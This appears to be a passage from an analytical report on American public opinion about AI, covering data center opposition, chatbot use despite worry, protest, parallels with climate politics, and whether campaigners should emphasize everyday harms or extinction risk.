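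But people can oppose a data center without worrying about what AI might do. According to Reason, voters' main worry about data centers is that they will raise electricity prices. CBS News found earlier in the year that people feared for the environment and local resources. In CBS's exit poll, though, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were also against having a data center nearby, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to one. An exit poll can't show whether people oppose data centers as a way to object to AI in general, or have come to dislike AI because they dislike data centers.

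### Using AI while worrying about it

Pew found that AI use grew quickly, though it should have stalled if worried people were refusing to use it. In February 2026, 49 percent of American adults said they use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, although Pew changed the question in between. Twenty-four percent use them every day. The Quinnipiac University poll from March also found that people were using AI more while their views of it got worse.

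Many people must therefore both use AI and want it restrained. If 86 percent of adults support independent safety standards and 49 percent use chatbots, at least 35 percent do both, because the two figures add up to 135 percent. This minimum is approximate because the figures come from polls taken seven months apart, but the true overlap is probably larger.

One reason is that people judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on society. Thirty percent of adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, while 31 percent expected a negative impact on themselves.

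Another reason is that one person's refusal achieves almost nothing. Suppose a chatbot saves a translator two hours a week. If she gives it up, she loses that time and AI companies carry on as before. If every worried user did the same, the companies would be affected, but she can't make the others join her. A law that binds the companies would solve this problem, so she can sensibly use the chatbot and vote for the law. Her use of AI isn't evidence that she is insincere about the danger, just as driving at the current speed limit isn't evidence that a driver opposes a lower one.

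Some AI use is also hardly voluntary. Pew found that 38 percent of employed adults use chatbots at work, some of them presumably because their employer expects it. Sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. For the election, 21 percent told AP-NORC they had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot.

People who use AI are only slightly less afraid of it than people who don't. In the Chapman survey, 46 percent of people who use AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never use it. Rutgers also found worry among people who use AI.

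### Refusal and protest

Some of the 51 percent of adults who do not use chatbots have no need for one or don't know how to use one. Others seem to object to them, given the anger among young non-users in Gallup's spring survey. Anger has also grown among adults in general, from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, according to Rutgers. This rise could matter more to campaigners than trends in worry, because anger tends to make people want to confront somebody and worry often doesn't. But no survey described here tracked what angry people did next.

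There is even less evidence about protests. In September 2025, a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. Very few people go that far for any cause. Polls could show how many people have written to a representative or signed a petition, but the GovAI review found few questions about what people do.

People also need to believe that acting will help. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears for his job, told The Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." If two-thirds of Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, many may see little point in writing to it. Local ballot measures avoid this problem because residents can see whether the council approves the building.

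### How far the comparison with climate change goes

Climate change suggests that concern about AI may not lead to action. Most Americans have told pollsters for years that they worry about global warming, and millions of people around the world joined climate strikes in September 2019. Yet when Gallup asked Americans in 2026 to name the country's most important problem, no more than 1 percent named the environment, pollution or climate change, about the same share as named technology. Many people who worry about the climate still drive and fly, much as people who worry about AI may keep using chatbots.

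Congress passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022, despite the issue's low salience among voters. Three years later, a new majority cut back many of its tax credits. Organized groups and party leaders can pass a law that few voters rank highly, but it may not last if few voters would punish politicians for repealing it. Rules for AI could have the same weakness, even with 86 percent in favor.

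Some differences between AI and climate change make action on AI easier. Cutting emissions affects how nearly everyone travels and heats their home, whereas safety standards for the most advanced AI systems would first affect a few companies. Americans are also less divided over AI than over climate change, which has split Democrats and Republicans for decades. Members of both parties gave similar answers when AP-NORC asked about keeping AI under human control. This advantage may not last, because the parties already differed by 22 points on whether AI is developing too fast.

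Other differences from climate change make action on AI harder. Scientists can measure rising temperatures and overwhelmingly agree that people are causing the rise. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction from AI in this way, and experts disagree widely about it. The climate also changes over decades, which gives public opinion time to catch up. If the people who expect extreme danger from AI within a few years are right, public opinion has much less time to do so. But a sudden incident like the attack on Hugging Face can get more attention in a week than a gradual rise in temperature.

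### Everyday harms or extinction?

Campaigners who want the public to act on AI disagree about which harms to emphasize. One side favors everyday harms such as lost jobs, higher bills and risks to children. It can point to the 2025 message test, in which jobs came first and existential risk last, to the local ballots in November, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. Those writers acted because their own work was at stake. That motive is becoming more common, though only a minority of workers have it. In a Gallup survey reported in WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds*, 27 percent of American workers worried that technology would soon make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

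Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and their anger about energy prices. If he is right, a campaign against a data center could bring people into a wider movement.

Some people think campaigners should talk about extinction directly, because rules that address everyday harms may do nothing about the gravest danger. A company that loses a vote in one county can build its data center in another. If people object to their electricity bills, the company can pay for its own power plant and train the same model. Supporters who joined over their bills might then stop campaigning. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk only about bills could also seem dishonest and lose people's trust when this comes out. And extinction is a less strange subject than it used to be, since about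 8 in 10 adults already want the government to keep AI under human control.

People who favor emphasizing everyday harms can reply that a coalition doesn't need a single motive. Independent safety standards could appeal both to a parent worried about chatbots and to someone worried about human survival. Believing that extinction is likely also doesn't seem to motivate people much by itself. In Jain's poll, voters who believed this ranked AI barely higher than other voters did.

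The disagreement depends largely on whether concern about a nearby harm leads people to support rules on the most dangerous systems. Researchers could use the November ballots to test this by comparing towns that voted on a data center with similar towns that did not, and by asking the same residents about safety standards for AI models before and after the campaigns. If support for the standards rose more in the towns that voted, and residents there also contacted their representatives about them more often, that would suggest local campaigns do more than move data centers elsewhere.
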